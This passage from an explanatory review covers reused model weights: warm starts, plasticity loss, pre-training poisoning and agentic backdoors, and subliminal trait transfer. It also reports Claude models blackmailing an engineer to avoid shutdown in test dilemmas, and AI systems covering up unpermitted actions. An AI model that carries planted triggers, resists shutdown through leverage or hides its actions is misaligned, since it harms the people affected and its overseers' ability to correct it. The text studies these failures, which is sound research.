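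The gap between inverse and forward losses varied widely. For one 7-billion-weight Llama model, the losses were 0.159 for inverse and 0.202 for forward training on general instructions, but 0.1719 and 0.1721 on questions about truthfulness. The two directions also used different answers as targets, and an earlier checkpoint's answers may simply be easier to predict. Every checkpoint had already had some fine-tuning, so none of these runs returned a model all the way to its pre-trained state.

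In another experiment, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned models on between 1,000 and 10,000 examples of safe answers, then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models trained on more safe answers started out safer but deteriorated faster before levelling off. Safety initially fell faster in larger models and in those with longer pre-training. However, the unsafe examples trained the models directly to give unsafe answers, so the experiment does not establish that a model will drift back when later training is unrelated to safety.

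In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned aligned Qwen and Llama models on 3,000 ordinary, harmless instruction examples, selected either by the size of the gradient each produced or at random. Before this training, 2.1% of attempts to get a harmful answer from the Qwen model succeeded. Afterwards, 18.4% succeeded if the examples had the largest gradients, 12.7% if they were random and 5.8% if they had mid-sized gradients.

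The examples with the largest gradients also left the models closer to their pre-trained versions, as the table shows. Both columns give KL divergences, so a lower number means more similar outputs.

| Model and training examples | Distance from pre-trained version | Distance from aligned version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, largest gradients | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Qwen, middling gradients | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Llama, largest gradients | 0.51 | 0.14 |
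| Llama, middling gradients | 0.68 | 0.06 |

This fits the elasticity theory, though Llama still ended much nearer to its aligned version than to its pre-trained one. Many of the examples with large gradients called for very short answers, whereas aligned models tend to write long ones, so some of the movement may have been a change of style. Bach and colleagues also checked whether these gradients pointed from the aligned weights back towards the pre-trained ones. They found a modest tendency in the last layer and none in the middle layers, and describe this evidence as preliminary.

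Tice and colleagues found no drift back when they trained their finished models on a further 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python programming. Misalignment rates stayed close to where post-training had left them. The models had already trained on similar material, so the gradients were probably small, which would reconcile this result with that of Bach and colleagues. If so, whether a model reverts depends on what the new data change in it, and models tend to be elastic only under some kinds of training.

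### Does a model that turns harmful revert to its base?

Fine-tuning a safety-trained model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code or risky financial advice, can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. One possible explanation is that the fine-tuning undoes the safety training, so the model goes back to behaving like its base model.

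If that were the full explanation, the fine-tuned model should give harmful answers to the same questions as the pre-trained model. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, using Qwen models with 32 billion weights and another language model to score each answer for harmlessness. The correlation between the two models' scores averaged 0.30 across 1,414 everyday questions and was also 0.30 across 320 questions about harmful subjects. The pre-trained model's scores therefore account for only about 9% of the variation in the fine-tuned model's scores.

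Even that 9% may overstate what the model inherited, because some questions lead almost any model to give harmful answers. Comparing the fine-tuned models with a pre-trained model from another family would show how much of the correlation comes from the questions, but the researchers had not yet done this.

The pre-trained model's internal activity predicted the later scores better than its answers did. Its activity on a question, before any narrow fine-tuning, predicted between 20% and 50% of the variation in those scores, and the safety-trained model's activity worked about as well. But the pattern of harmful answers also changed with the fine-tuning data, which would not happen if each model were only returning to the same base. Better pre-training may not prevent emergent misalignment either, since Tice and colleagues added text about aligned AI and their models still developed it.

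### Behaviours planted in pre-training data

Anyone can publish text on the web, so a malicious person could try to plant a behaviour in a future base model. Researchers have tested whether such a behaviour would survive post-training.

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) pre-trained models with between 600 million and 7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens each. When 0.1% of this data was designed to plant a behaviour, three of the four behaviours they tried survived both supervised fine-tuning and preference training. The simplest survived even when the data planting it made up only 0.001% of the tokens.

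*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to agents, models that carry out tasks on a computer, and added reinforcement learning to the post-training. Poisoning 0.1% of the pre-training data was again enough. In the strongest case, the planted behaviour appeared at least once in 32 attempts on 92.0% of test prompts after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. A behaviour that appears in only 8% of single attempts could produce figures this high, though one occurrence may be enough for an attacker.

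These figures are for a model with 4 billion weights. The final rate was 51.9% with 1.7 billion weights and 13.1% with 0.6 billion, so larger models were more susceptible over this range. A different version of the planted behaviour reached only 10.5% in the largest model.

The behaviour was rare in the base models and emerged during supervised fine-tuning, when the models learned the format of a conversation. T5's belief bias also became visible only after fine-tuning. Testing a base model for a fault is therefore not enough to rule out the fault after fine-tuning.

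Testing the finished model can also miss the planted behaviour, which depended on a particular cue. Without the cue, the models produced the behaviour in at most 0.06% of attempts and did about as well as clean models on ordinary tests. The post-training data did not contain the cue either, so, as with the suitcase charge in the taxi example, nothing in that data directly penalised what the model had learned. The behaviour could therefore survive even though nobody was trying to preserve it.

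### Subliminal learning

Shared weights can also let a trait pass from one model to another through seemingly unrelated data. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a teacher model a preference for an animal and had it write sequences of numbers. A student model with the same starting weights became more likely to prefer that animal after being fine-tuned on the numbers. This mostly did not happen when the student's starting weights differed from the teacher's.

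A simple calculation shows why the starting weights matter. Suppose the student has weights θ, and the teacher has weights θ + Δ, where the small change Δ gave it the preference. On any input, their outputs differ by approximately JΔ, where J is the table of slopes that says how each output responds to each weight. One small step of gradient descent on the squared difference changes the student's weights by

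2λ JᵀJΔ

where λ is the learning rate and Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. To find out whether this step goes in the teacher's direction, one multiplies it by Δ, which gives 2λ|JΔ|². That number is never negative. Imitating the teacher on any subject at all therefore moves the student towards the teacher's weights or, at worst, not away from them, and the preference can come along.

The argument fails if the student starts from unrelated weights. The two models then also differ in everything that distinguishes one training run from another, so copying the teacher's numbers may not reproduce the small change that gave the teacher its preference.

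Cloud and colleagues report that the standard GPT-4.1 shares its starting weights with GPT-4o, which would explain why each model picked up animal preferences from numbers the other had written. An OpenAI developer had said in an interview that the standard GPT-4.1 reused an older pre-trained model. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini and nano do not share GPT-4o's starting weights.

Subliminal learning makes some inherited faults harder to keep out. When Moonshot built Kimi K2.5, it started from K2's weights and also fine-tuned on K2's answers, the combination that favours subliminal learning. There is no evidence that a harmful trait passed between them this way. But a developer in that position could not rely on removing every answer that mentions a known fault, because the remaining answers might still transmit it.

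### Later training that changes behaviour broadly

Later training may still change inherited behaviour. In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that in fictional dilemmas, models from several companies sometimes took seriously harmful actions, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues investigated why Claude did this and how to stop it.

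Kutasov and colleagues concluded that post-training had mostly failed to cover such behaviour, rather than accidentally rewarding it. Nearly all of the safety training for Claude 4 consisted of conversations, whereas in the dilemmas the model acted on its own and used software tools. They think that in these unfamiliar situations Claude fell back on what it had learned in pre-training about how AI systems behave, probably in part from science fiction. In one of the dilemmas, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as if the effect of the safety training depended partly on the name.

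Kutasov and colleagues fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptation in similar dilemmas, but this reduced its misalignment rate only from 22% to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the examples also included good ethical reasoning for the choice, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data.

They got the same improvement from a much smaller dataset of 3 million tokens that contained no such dilemmas. It consisted of conversations in which a user faces an ethical problem and the model gives advice. Before training, Claude had rewritten each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without this step, the misalignment rate was much higher, at 19%.

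The model trained on advice also did better on a broad automated assessment than models trained directly on the dilemmas. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on similar dilemmas, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very unlike its training. Training can therefore reduce misbehaviour on one test while leaving most of the fault in place.

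Before any conversational training, Kutasov and colleagues also trained base models on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories of AI systems behaving well, to try to change the models' expectations. A large dataset of this kind cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, and the improvement lasted through reinforcement learning. Like the late addition of aligned text by Tice and colleagues, this method let the developer correct an existing base model without repeating its pre-training.

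The documents a model is trained on before safety training can also affect what it learns from that training. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing a specification of how they should behave, then gave them identical alignment fine-tuning. Models trained on documents about different specifications could end up with different values. The same examples of good behaviour are usually compatible with several principles, and the earlier documents seem to influence which one the model learns.

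Anthropic's successes have not settled the question even within the company. In December, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reported that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. By then, Claude and other AI systems had carried out cyberattacks on real people and systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take.

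Such failures do not necessarily come from the base model, because reinforcement learning can also teach bad habits. Telling these two causes apart would require a comparison like that of Tice and colleagues, but at the scale of a leading company's models. Lindsey's team instead looks for causes by examining the finished models' internal activity when they misbehave.

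## When a fresh start beats old weights on the same data

Inherited weights can make a new model worse even when nobody can find a mistake in them. To find out whether this has happened, the developer has to train a second model from scratch, which they had hoped to avoid by reusing the weights.

### The warm-start gap

Ash and Adams measured the harm in a simple case, which they call a warm start. They trained one network on a random half of an image collection until it stopped improving, then on the whole collection. They trained a fresh network on the whole collection from the beginning. The networks were ResNet-18s trained with Adam, the optimizer AdamW is based on. The table gives their accuracy (%) on images kept out of training. SVHN is a collection of photographed house numbers.

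| Dataset | After the first half | Warm start, then all the data | From scratch on all the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 70.5 | 74.4 | 78.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 31.5 | 35.0 | 41.4 |
| SVHN | 92.3 | 93.5 | 93.6 |

On CIFAR-10, the second half of the data raised accuracy by 3.9 points in the warm-started network and 7.5 points in the fresh one. On CIFAR-100, the gains were 3.5 and 9.9 points. On SVHN, an easier task, the difference was smaller than the variation between runs. Every warm-started network beat its parent, so a developer who compared only those two would have seen no problem.

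The warm-started networks fitted their training images as well as the fresh ones did, but they were worse at classifying images outside the training data.

Logistic regression, a much simpler model with a single layer of weights, showed almost no gap. With Adam, it scored 33.3% after a warm start and 33.8% from scratch on CIFAR-10, and 22.2% and 22.4% on SVHN. Its loss has only one valley, unlike a deep network's, which has many, so training leads to nearly the same place from any starting point, as it did in the taxi example with one weight.

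The gap grew when Ash and Adams added CIFAR-10 images 1,000 at a time and retrained the network after each addition. The gap also appeared in a different kind of network that classified film reviews as favourable or not.

### What happens in the second round

Ash and Adams hoped to avoid the damage by ending the first round early. They saved a checkpoint after every five passes through the first half of the data and started the second round from each one. Even a few passes lowered the final accuracy.

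In the second round, new images produced much larger gradients than old ones because the network already classified the old ones correctly and confidently. The new images therefore dominated the early training steps, whereas a fresh network learns from both halves of the data at once. Ash and Adams suggest that the first round may rule out the solutions that would most naturally explain all the data.

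They also tried every combination of three learning rates and four batch sizes (the number of examples used in each step), varying them separately in each round. Some warm-started networks matched the fresh ones, but they took about as long to train. Their final weights also had little correlation with their starting weights, so these settings improved the results by erasing most of what the networks had inherited.

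Standard ways of improving generalisation did not close the gap either. For example, a strong penalty on large weights helped both networks, but the warm-started one reached 63.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and the fresh one 72.7%.

The accuracies in these experiments are low for such datasets. Ash and Adams used no data augmentation, the routine practice of randomly cropping, flipping or otherwise altering training images so that the network cannot memorise each one. They also kept the learning rate constant in almost all their experiments, usually at 0.001. The gap remained in one additional test with a standard learning-rate schedule, but they did not test whether it remains with augmentation.

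### Shrink and perturb

Ash and Adams proposed a remedy that changes the old weights once, before each new round of training:

new weight = λ × old weight + noise

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1, not the learning rate, and the noise is a small random number. In practice, the noise came from the scaled-down weights of a freshly initialised network. Setting λ = 1 with no noise gives an ordinary warm start, while λ = 0 removes everything inherited from the old network.

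Multiplying every weight by λ can leave a network's answers unchanged. Many networks use a function called ReLU between layers, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone, so halving its input halves its output. If a network has L such layers and no constant terms, shrinking all the weights multiplies each of its final scores by λ^L. The highest score, which determines the network's answer, is still the highest.

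But its confidence falls. Suppose a three-layer network gives a picture a score of 10 for "cat" and 5 for "dog". The usual conversion to probabilities depends on the difference between the scores, and a difference of 5 makes "cat" 99.3% likely. Setting λ = 0.6 multiplies the scores by 0.216 and reduces the difference to 1.08, which makes "cat" only 74.6% likely.

If the picture does show a cat, it matters again for training. The gradient on the scores is proportional to the probability the network gives to wrong answers, and that probability has risen from 0.7% to 25%. Old examples that had almost stopped affecting the weights regain influence, and in the experiments their gradients came much closer in size to those of the new examples. The network also keeps its wrong answers after the shrinking, but with lower confidence, so further training can change them more easily.

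The argument holds exactly only for simple networks, but the ResNet tolerated all but extreme shrinking. When images arrived 1,000 at a time, shrinking with λ = 0.6 gave the same accuracy as starting from scratch at every round and took much less training time. Some smaller values of λ gave better accuracy than a fresh start. They took longer to train than λ = 0.6 because less of the old solution remained, but were faster than starting again.

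Adding noise to the old weights without shrinking them worked badly. In one test, a plain warm start reached 50.8% accuracy in 14 minutes, and a fresh network reached 55.2% in 34 minutes. Adding a lot of noise raised the warm-started network's accuracy to 54.4%, but training took 165 minutes. Shrinking only the last layer did not help either.

### Memorised detail and wrong labels

*DASH* (2024) attributes the gap to memorised noise, meaning accidental details of individual training images. Half a dataset may contain too few examples for a network to learn some of a category's subtler features, but the network can still fit the images that depend on those features by memorising their accidental details. When the other half arrives, the network already classifies the memorised images correctly, so they produce little gradient and it learns less from them than a fresh network would. *DASH*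 proposes shrinking weights selectively to remove the memorised details and keep the useful features.

This explanation fits the unequal gradients well, but it fits less well with the damage Ash and Adams saw after only a few passes over the data, when a network has usually memorised little.

In *Slow and Steady Wins the Race*, Lee, Cho and colleagues (2024) repeated the warm-start experiment with four datasets and four kinds of network. They varied the first round's share of the data from 10% to 100% and replaced up to half of its labels with random ones. The second round always used the full dataset with correct labels. Final accuracy fell as the first dataset got smaller and as more of its labels were random, and the two effects added to each other.

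In the second round of the random-label experiments, the networks were trained with the correct label for every image. They learned to reproduce nearly all of these labels, yet they still did worse on new images than networks that had never seen the wrong ones. Lee and colleagues measured overall accuracy, so their results do not show whether the networks repeated the particular errors they had been taught.

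Lee and colleagues then tested remedies under the worst conditions, with 10% of the data and half the labels random. Four methods designed to keep a network able to fit new data made no difference to accuracy on unseen images, since the networks could already fit the new data. Data augmentation and penalties on large weights helped but did not close the gap with networks trained from scratch. Moving the weights 80% of the way back to their initial random values, a version of shrink and perturb without the noise, helped on all four datasets.

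Lee and colleagues tested a gentler method. They trained one network quickly while a second kept a slowly changing average of the first network's weights, and every ten passes through the data they reset the first network to that average. This beat even a fresh network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but it was less effective on Tiny ImageNet, where the original gap was larger.

### Steps that are too small for the weights

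Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, propose that a warm-started network changes its inherited features too little. Weights often grow during training, and many networks contain steps that cancel out the overall scale of the weights. What matters in such networks is how large each step is relative to the weights. For optimizers such as Adam, this is roughly

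effective learning rate = learning rate / size of the weights

where the size is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. If the weights triple in size during the first round, the same learning rate changes them only a third as much in proportion. The second round then begins with a network that is harder to change, even if the developer restores the original learning rate.

Lyle and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by first training on 10%, 50% or 100% of the images and then on all of them. They rescaled the weights to their original size throughout training and raised the learning rate again for the second round. The final accuracy was then the same whatever the size of the first dataset. Either step alone worked less well.

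A second experiment suggests that features remain changeable for a long time. Lyle and colleagues trained a small network to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 117, using 20% of the possible pairs. Such a network usually memorises these pairs within about a thousand steps but fails on the others until its internal features change, sometimes much later. Raising the learning rate to a peak of 0.01 brought about this change even after several hundred thousand steps of memorisation, though a peak of 0.001 was too low.

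These results show that inherited weights need not limit final accuracy, but they don't show that inherited weights save time. Each round on CIFAR-10 lasted 70 passes, regardless of what the network had already learned, and Ash and Adams had already closed the accuracy gap with settings that gave up the time savings. Large weights also may not have caused the original gap, since a remedy can work without reversing the cause, and Lee and colleagues had found no consistent relationship between the size of a network's weights and its accuracy after a warm start.

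### How much of the gap survives ordinary training

The accuracy gap between warm-started and fresh networks is much smaller with the training methods that developers normally use. *DASH* reports that, with augmentation, a learning-rate schedule and a penalty on large weights, warm-started networks reached 94.35% on CIFAR-10 and fresh ones reached 94.73%. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 74.10% and 75.98%. Shrink and perturb scored lower than the plain warm start on both datasets, so it is not a safe default when the gap is already small.

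Other tests give conflicting results about which remedies work. Ash and Adams found that penalties on large weights did not remove the gap, but *Recovering Plasticity of Neural Networks via Soft Weight Rescaling* (2025) reports that such penalties usually made small warm-started networks more accurate than fresh ones. The penalties gave no advantage in VGG-16, a larger network, where shrink and perturb did better.

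In *Step Out and Seek Around*, Shen, Yin and colleagues (2024) split ImageNet, which is far larger than the CIFAR datasets, into ten equal parts and added one part at a time, keeping the earlier ones. At each stage they trained a ResNet-50 with the same settings from the previous stage's weights, from shrunken and perturbed versions of those weights, and from scratch. The table gives the accuracy (%) at four of the stages.

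| Share of ImageNet available | From scratch | Warm start | Shrink and perturb |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61.11 | 59.96 | 61.64 |
| 50% | 71.94 | 71.49 | 72.66 |
| 80% | 75.97 | 76.20 | 76.42 |
| 100% | 77.30 | 77.61 | 77.83 |

The warm-started network was behind at first but 0.3 points ahead by the end. Longer training alone might account for this lead, since over the ten stages the network went through about five and a half times as many images as the last network trained from scratch. The lead therefore does not prove that the old weights had become a better starting point.

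When Shen and colleagues discarded the old images after each stage, a warm-started network reached 59.91% after the tenth part, while a fresh network trained on that part alone reached 50.01%. A fresh start can compete only if the developer still has the old data, and people who download a model often don't have it.

*Revisiting Warm-Start Training* reports that warm starts do no harm under standard training methods, including data augmentation. It covers networks trained from scratch, fine-tuning of pre-trained models and training of large general-purpose models. This agrees with the results of Ibrahim and colleagues, who raised the learning rate again, replayed old data and got updated language models that matched retrained ones. The paper's finding is harder to reconcile with the difference of almost two points that *DASH* reports on CIFAR-100.

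The original result therefore seems partly due to unusual training conditions. If memorisation causes the damage, augmentation would reduce it by making images harder to memorise. Lee and colleagues provide the best evidence that a substantial gap can survive augmentation. Their networks had first trained on very little data with many wrong labels, so developers with a large, clean original dataset have less reason to worry.

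### Moving to a different kind of data

When the new data differ in kind from the old, inherited features may be irrelevant to the new task, and negative transfer becomes a risk. Ash and Adams trained networks on one image collection and then on varying amounts of another. The old weights usually helped when there was little target data, but past a certain amount, a fresh network often did better. When the two collections were very different, the fresh network sometimes did better with any amount of data. Shrink and perturb, with λ = 0.3, did at least as well as the better of the two in each case. These networks, too, were trained without augmentation, which may have exaggerated the harm.

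*Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training* (He, Girshick and Dollár, 2018) showed how much comparisons between fresh and pre-trained networks depend on the length of training. The networks learned to find and label objects in COCO photographs, starting either from random weights or from weights trained on ImageNet. The pre-trained networks improved faster at first, but the fresh ones caught up with enough training. With only 10,000 photographs, the pre-trained network scored 26.0 out of 100 after 60,000 steps, and the fresh one scored 25.9 after 220,000. Stopping both at 60,000 steps would have made pre-training look essential.

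With 1,000 photographs, longer training did not close the gap, and the pre-trained network scored 9.9 while the one trained from scratch scored 3.5. Pre-training also kept its advantage on PASCAL VOC, another object-detection dataset, with a score of 82.7 compared with 77.6 for training from scratch. That test used about 15,000 photographs, more than the 10,000 that had been enough to close the gap on COCO. But each PASCAL photograph contains fewer labelled objects on average, so the number of photographs alone can overstate how much a network has to learn from.

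How much pre-training helps also depends on the size of the network. In *Transfusion* (2019), Raghu, Zhang and colleagues trained networks to detect eye disease in about 250,000 retinal photographs, which look nothing like the everyday objects in ImageNet. A ResNet-50 reached an AUC of 0.967 with ImageNet weights and 0.964 without them. With only 5,000 photographs, it reached 0.946 and 0.922. A much smaller network gained little from pre-training on the same 5,000, scoring 0.939 with ImageNet weights and 0.936 without them. When both networks were trained from scratch on those photographs, the smaller one did better.

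Raghu and colleagues drew new random weights with the same average and spread as the pre-trained ones in each layer, and this alone made training faster. Some of the benefit of inheriting weights therefore did not come from anything the old network had learned about images, so a developer who sees faster training cannot assume that the old knowledge is responsible.

Negative transfer is not inevitable when datasets differ. Plested and Gedeon (2022), in *Deep transfer learning for image classification*, argue that many reported failures occur because researchers take methods designed for large target datasets that closely resemble the source and use them on smaller, less similar ones. How suddenly the data change may also matter. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) reports that the loss of learning ability is less of a problem when data change gradually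 than when one task abruptly replaces another.

### Good features that fine-tuning damages

Old weights can also lose their advantage during fine-tuning. In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) compared full fine-tuning with training only the last layer on ten tests that each included data from a different source or in a different style from the fine-tuning data. Full fine-tuning was on average 2 percentage points more accurate on data like the fine-tuning examples, but 7 points less accurate on the unfamiliar data.

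They trace the damage to the new output layer, which begins with random weights. The gradients for the earlier layers pass through it, so the first steps adjust good features to suit an untrained layer. These steps mainly change the features for inputs like those in the fine-tuning data. Features for other inputs stay closer to their old values, so they don't match the output layer, which has been fitted to the changed features.

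Kumar and colleagues therefore trained the last layer first, with the rest frozen, and then trained all the layers. The last layer already worked reasonably well with the inherited features when the second stage began, so fitting the new data required less change to those features. Average accuracy was 1 percentage point higher than with ordinary full fine-tuning on familiar data and 10 points higher on unfamiliar data.

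Protecting inherited features helps only if the features are good. Lubana and colleagues' networks still mostly relied on the planted box after training that began with the last layer. A low loss on the old task is weak evidence that the features will suit a new one, as Yang and Park found with models that had poor internal maps.

The amount of target data is the most reliable guide to whether old weights will help. They usually help when labelled examples are few, even if the source is only loosely related. With plentiful data and enough training time, a fresh network can often match one that starts from old weights, and may outperform it if the old data were scarce, mislabelled or very different from the new. The point at which a fresh start becomes better depends on the network and both datasets, and Ash and Adams concluded that it cannot easily be predicted.

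## How long training can reduce the ability to learn

Most warm-start experiments have only two rounds of training. Over many rounds, or one very long one, a network can gradually become worse at learning anything new. This loss of plasticity is different from forgetting. A model that learns French and then German has forgotten something if its French gets worse, and has lost plasticity if it now needs more training to learn Spanish than it would have needed before.

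Researchers measure plasticity loss against different baselines. Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks*, say that a network has lost plasticity if it can no longer reduce its training loss as effectively as a randomly initialised network. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, say that a model has lost plasticity if it improves less than it used to under a fixed training budget. A model that learns more slowly than it once did, but still faster than a fresh network, has lost plasticity only by the second definition, and its weights would still be a better starting point than random ones.

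The simplest way to measure plasticity is to give a network a long series of tasks and record how well it learns each one. The tasks must be equally difficult, or a falling score may only mean that they are getting harder. *Understanding plasticity in neural networks* (2023) instead uses a probe task kept out of the series. Researchers copy the network at intervals, train each copy on the probe and then discard it, so the original never learns the probe. Every copy faces the same task, though some may do better because the network's recent training resembled it.

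### Image classifiers and a walking robot

Psychologists had noticed loss of plasticity in small networks by about 2000. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024), Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues tested for it much more systematically. Each task was to tell apart two of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, such as cats and houses, which gives about half a million possible tasks. For each one, they trained a network for 250 passes through 1,200 small images, then tested it on 200 others. They reset only the output layer between tasks. The network got up to 88% right on early tasks, but by the 2,000th it did little better than a linear classifier, and at some learning rates worse.

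Another experiment included methods that usually shrink the warm-start gap, such as augmentation, a learning-rate schedule and a penalty on large weights. A ResNet-18 learned five CIFAR-100 categories, then ten, and so on up to 100, with all the old images kept in the training set. It was more accurate at first than networks trained from scratch on the same categories, but it fell behind after 40 categories and ended 5% less accurate. In Shen and colleagues' ten-stage ImageNet experiment, the warm-started network had ended slightly ahead. The difference may come from the number of stages, or from the new categories added throughout the CIFAR-100 experiment.

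Dohare and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to teach a simulated ant-like robot to walk and changed the friction of the floor every 2 million steps. The standard algorithm did well until the first change and then got worse and worse. Even when friction stayed constant, performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. By 20 million steps, the robot failed in every episode. The data still changed in this case, because the robot's experiences depended on how it moved.

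### Four possible causes

To look for causes, Dohare and colleagues trained small networks on a series of handwritten-digit tasks, each with the pixels shuffled differently. As the networks got worse at learning, more of their units became inactive, their weights grew, and their units' activity became more repetitive.

A unit with the ReLU function outputs max(0, z), where z is the weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. Suppose z = x − 2 and the input x is always between 0 and 1. Then z is always negative, so the unit always outputs zero, even after a small change in its weights. Its gradient is therefore zero, and gradient descent cannot make it active again unless its inputs change. At one learning rate, up to 25% of units had died in this way after 800 tasks. Lyle and colleagues also describe "zombie" units, for which z is always positive. If z = x + 2, for example, the unit outputs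 x + 2. It still has a gradient, but it acts as a linear function.

Units are especially likely to die just after a task changes. The network is then confidently wrong, so its gradients are large, and the first training steps mostly reduce its confidence in the old answers. These steps tend to move z in the same direction for every input, which can push a unit out of its useful range. Some units recover later, as the network learns to distinguish the new examples.

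As weights grow, each training step changes them proportionally less, as in the warm-start experiments. Larger weights can also make attention, which determines which earlier tokens a language model uses, concentrate almost entirely on one token. Small weight changes then have little effect on the output. If weights grow faster in some layers than in others, a single learning rate may no longer suit every layer.

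Repetitive activity means that a layer with many units represents only a few distinct features. Dohare and colleagues measured this by the effective rank:

effective rank = exp(−Σ pₖ log pₖ)

A layer's activity varies along several independent directions, and pₖ is the strength of direction k as a share of the total. Four equally strong directions give an effective rank of 4. If one direction has 97% of the total and three others have 1% each, the effective rank is about 1.2. Such a layer may be good enough for the old task but provide few distinct features for learning a new one.

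Gradients are poorly conditioned when the loss is much steeper in some directions than in others. For example, the loss 50a² + ½b² has a gradient of 100a for one weight and b for the other. With a learning rate above 0.02, the error in a grows at every step. With a rate of 0.01, gradient descent corrects a in one step but takes 69 steps to halve b.

Lyle and colleagues found a related problem when they compared the gradients of a network's outputs for different examples. In networks that had lost plasticity, these gradients overlapped more than in a fresh network, so correcting one answer disturbed others. Dead units could cause this, as could training a network to predict numbers with a large average. The network represented the average along one direction, and activity in that direction was much larger than the rest. The larger the average, the worse the network learned a later task, even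 though the data had not changed during the first round of training.

### Separating the causes

None of these causes explains every case. *Understanding plasticity in neural networks* tests weight size, rank and the number of dead units as explanations, with largely negative results. Dohare and colleagues found that dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, worsened the loss of plasticity but left all three measurements about the same as in ordinary training.

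Lyle and colleagues concluded that several causes of a network's declining ability to learn can act independently, so preventing one may leave the others. They combined layer normalisation, which rescales the sums entering a layer's units to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, with a penalty on large weights. This combination prevented the decline in all their classification tests, and networks with both tended to improve over 20 successive tasks. In reinforcement learning, however, the penalty interfered with learning, and layer normalisation alone brought only modest gains on Atari video games.

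Dohare and colleagues found that a different kind of normalisation helped at first but eventually made matters worse, so the type of normalisation may matter. In October 2026, Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues wrote in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* that the causal mechanisms had still not been clearly identified.

### Eight languages in rotation

Modern language models commonly use both layer normalisation and weight decay. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, at the AI company Zyphra, tested whether models with both would still lose plasticity when trained on ordinary text. Their eight models had between 5 million and 314 million weights, not counting the table that converts tokens into numbers.

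Each model trained on 5 billion tokens of English, then Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Russian, and then started the cycle again with newly drawn samples. After each cycle of 40 billion tokens, the researchers trained a copy on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, which is not closely related to any of the eight. They measured the loss on unseen Vietnamese text every 95 steps and calculated the area under the resulting curve. The score after cycle k was

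change in % = 100 × (Aₖ / A₁ − 1)

where Aₖ is the area after cycle k and A₁ is the area after the first. A positive score means that the model learned Vietnamese less well than it had after one cycle. The researchers reset the optimizer's running averages before each task, so outdated averages cannot explain the results.

The models with 5 million and 12 million weights began to get worse after the first cycle, and the one with 83 million began to get worse after the seventh. The largest model at first learned Vietnamese better after practising other languages, and its area fell by more than 1.5%, but eventually it got worse too.

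Locating the turning points more precisely was difficult because the language just before the probe also affected the result. For the smallest model, the area was 1.7% larger after Russian than after English. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues therefore added probes only after Chinese and German, which helped with Vietnamese about as much as Russian did. They averaged neighbouring results and took the lowest point of each curve as the onset of plasticity loss. They then fitted a formula to the eight onsets:

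onset in tasks = 0.000013 × P^0.8269

Here P is the number of weights, and each task is 5 billion tokens in one language. The table compares the observed onsets with those the formula gives.

| Weights (millions) | Observed onset (tasks) | Onset from the formula | Tokens at observed onset (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 4 | 30 |
| 12 | 6 | 9 | 30 |
| 27 | 16 | 19 | 80 |
| 39 | 18 | 25 | 90 |
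| 53 | 54 | 32 | 270 |
| 83 | 54 | 46 | 270 |
| 106 | 62 | 56 | 310 |
| 314 | 118 | 138 | 590 |

By this formula, doubling a model's size makes the onset only about 1.8 times later, so Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues expect diminishing returns from larger models. But the exponent has a standard error of 0.10, so the onset could also grow in proportion to size. A straight line fitted the eight points almost as well, but predicted models left out of the fit less accurately.

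The researchers tried mixing all eight languages throughout training with the three smallest models, and all three eventually got worse. The model with 27 million weights fell below its initial performance after 475 billion tokens, compared with 320 billion when the languages alternated. Abrupt changes between languages may have sped up the decline, but they were not necessary for it.

The researchers could not attribute the loss of plasticity to any one cause. In the model with 53 million weights, the average weight grew for seven cycles while learning improved. In the model with 106 million, the average weight shrank while learning got worse. More than 95% of the units in one layer of the 53-million model became nearly inactive, yet the 12-million model, which lost the most plasticity, had no increase in inactive units after the fifth cycle. Some attention heads, the separate parts of the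 attention mechanism, came to focus on very few tokens or to spread their attention almost evenly, but neither change consistently coincided with the loss of plasticity.

*The Kinetics of Training* (Dong, 2026) reports a more specific cause of models losing the ability to learn one kind of skill. Small Pythia models that trained for too long without examples of the skill could no longer learn it, although their ordinary loss kept falling. Resetting the attention weights that determine which tokens to look at restored the ability in all six runs, but resetting the weights that determine what information to take from those tokens never did. The skill depended on several attention heads working together, so the result may not apply to learning a new language.

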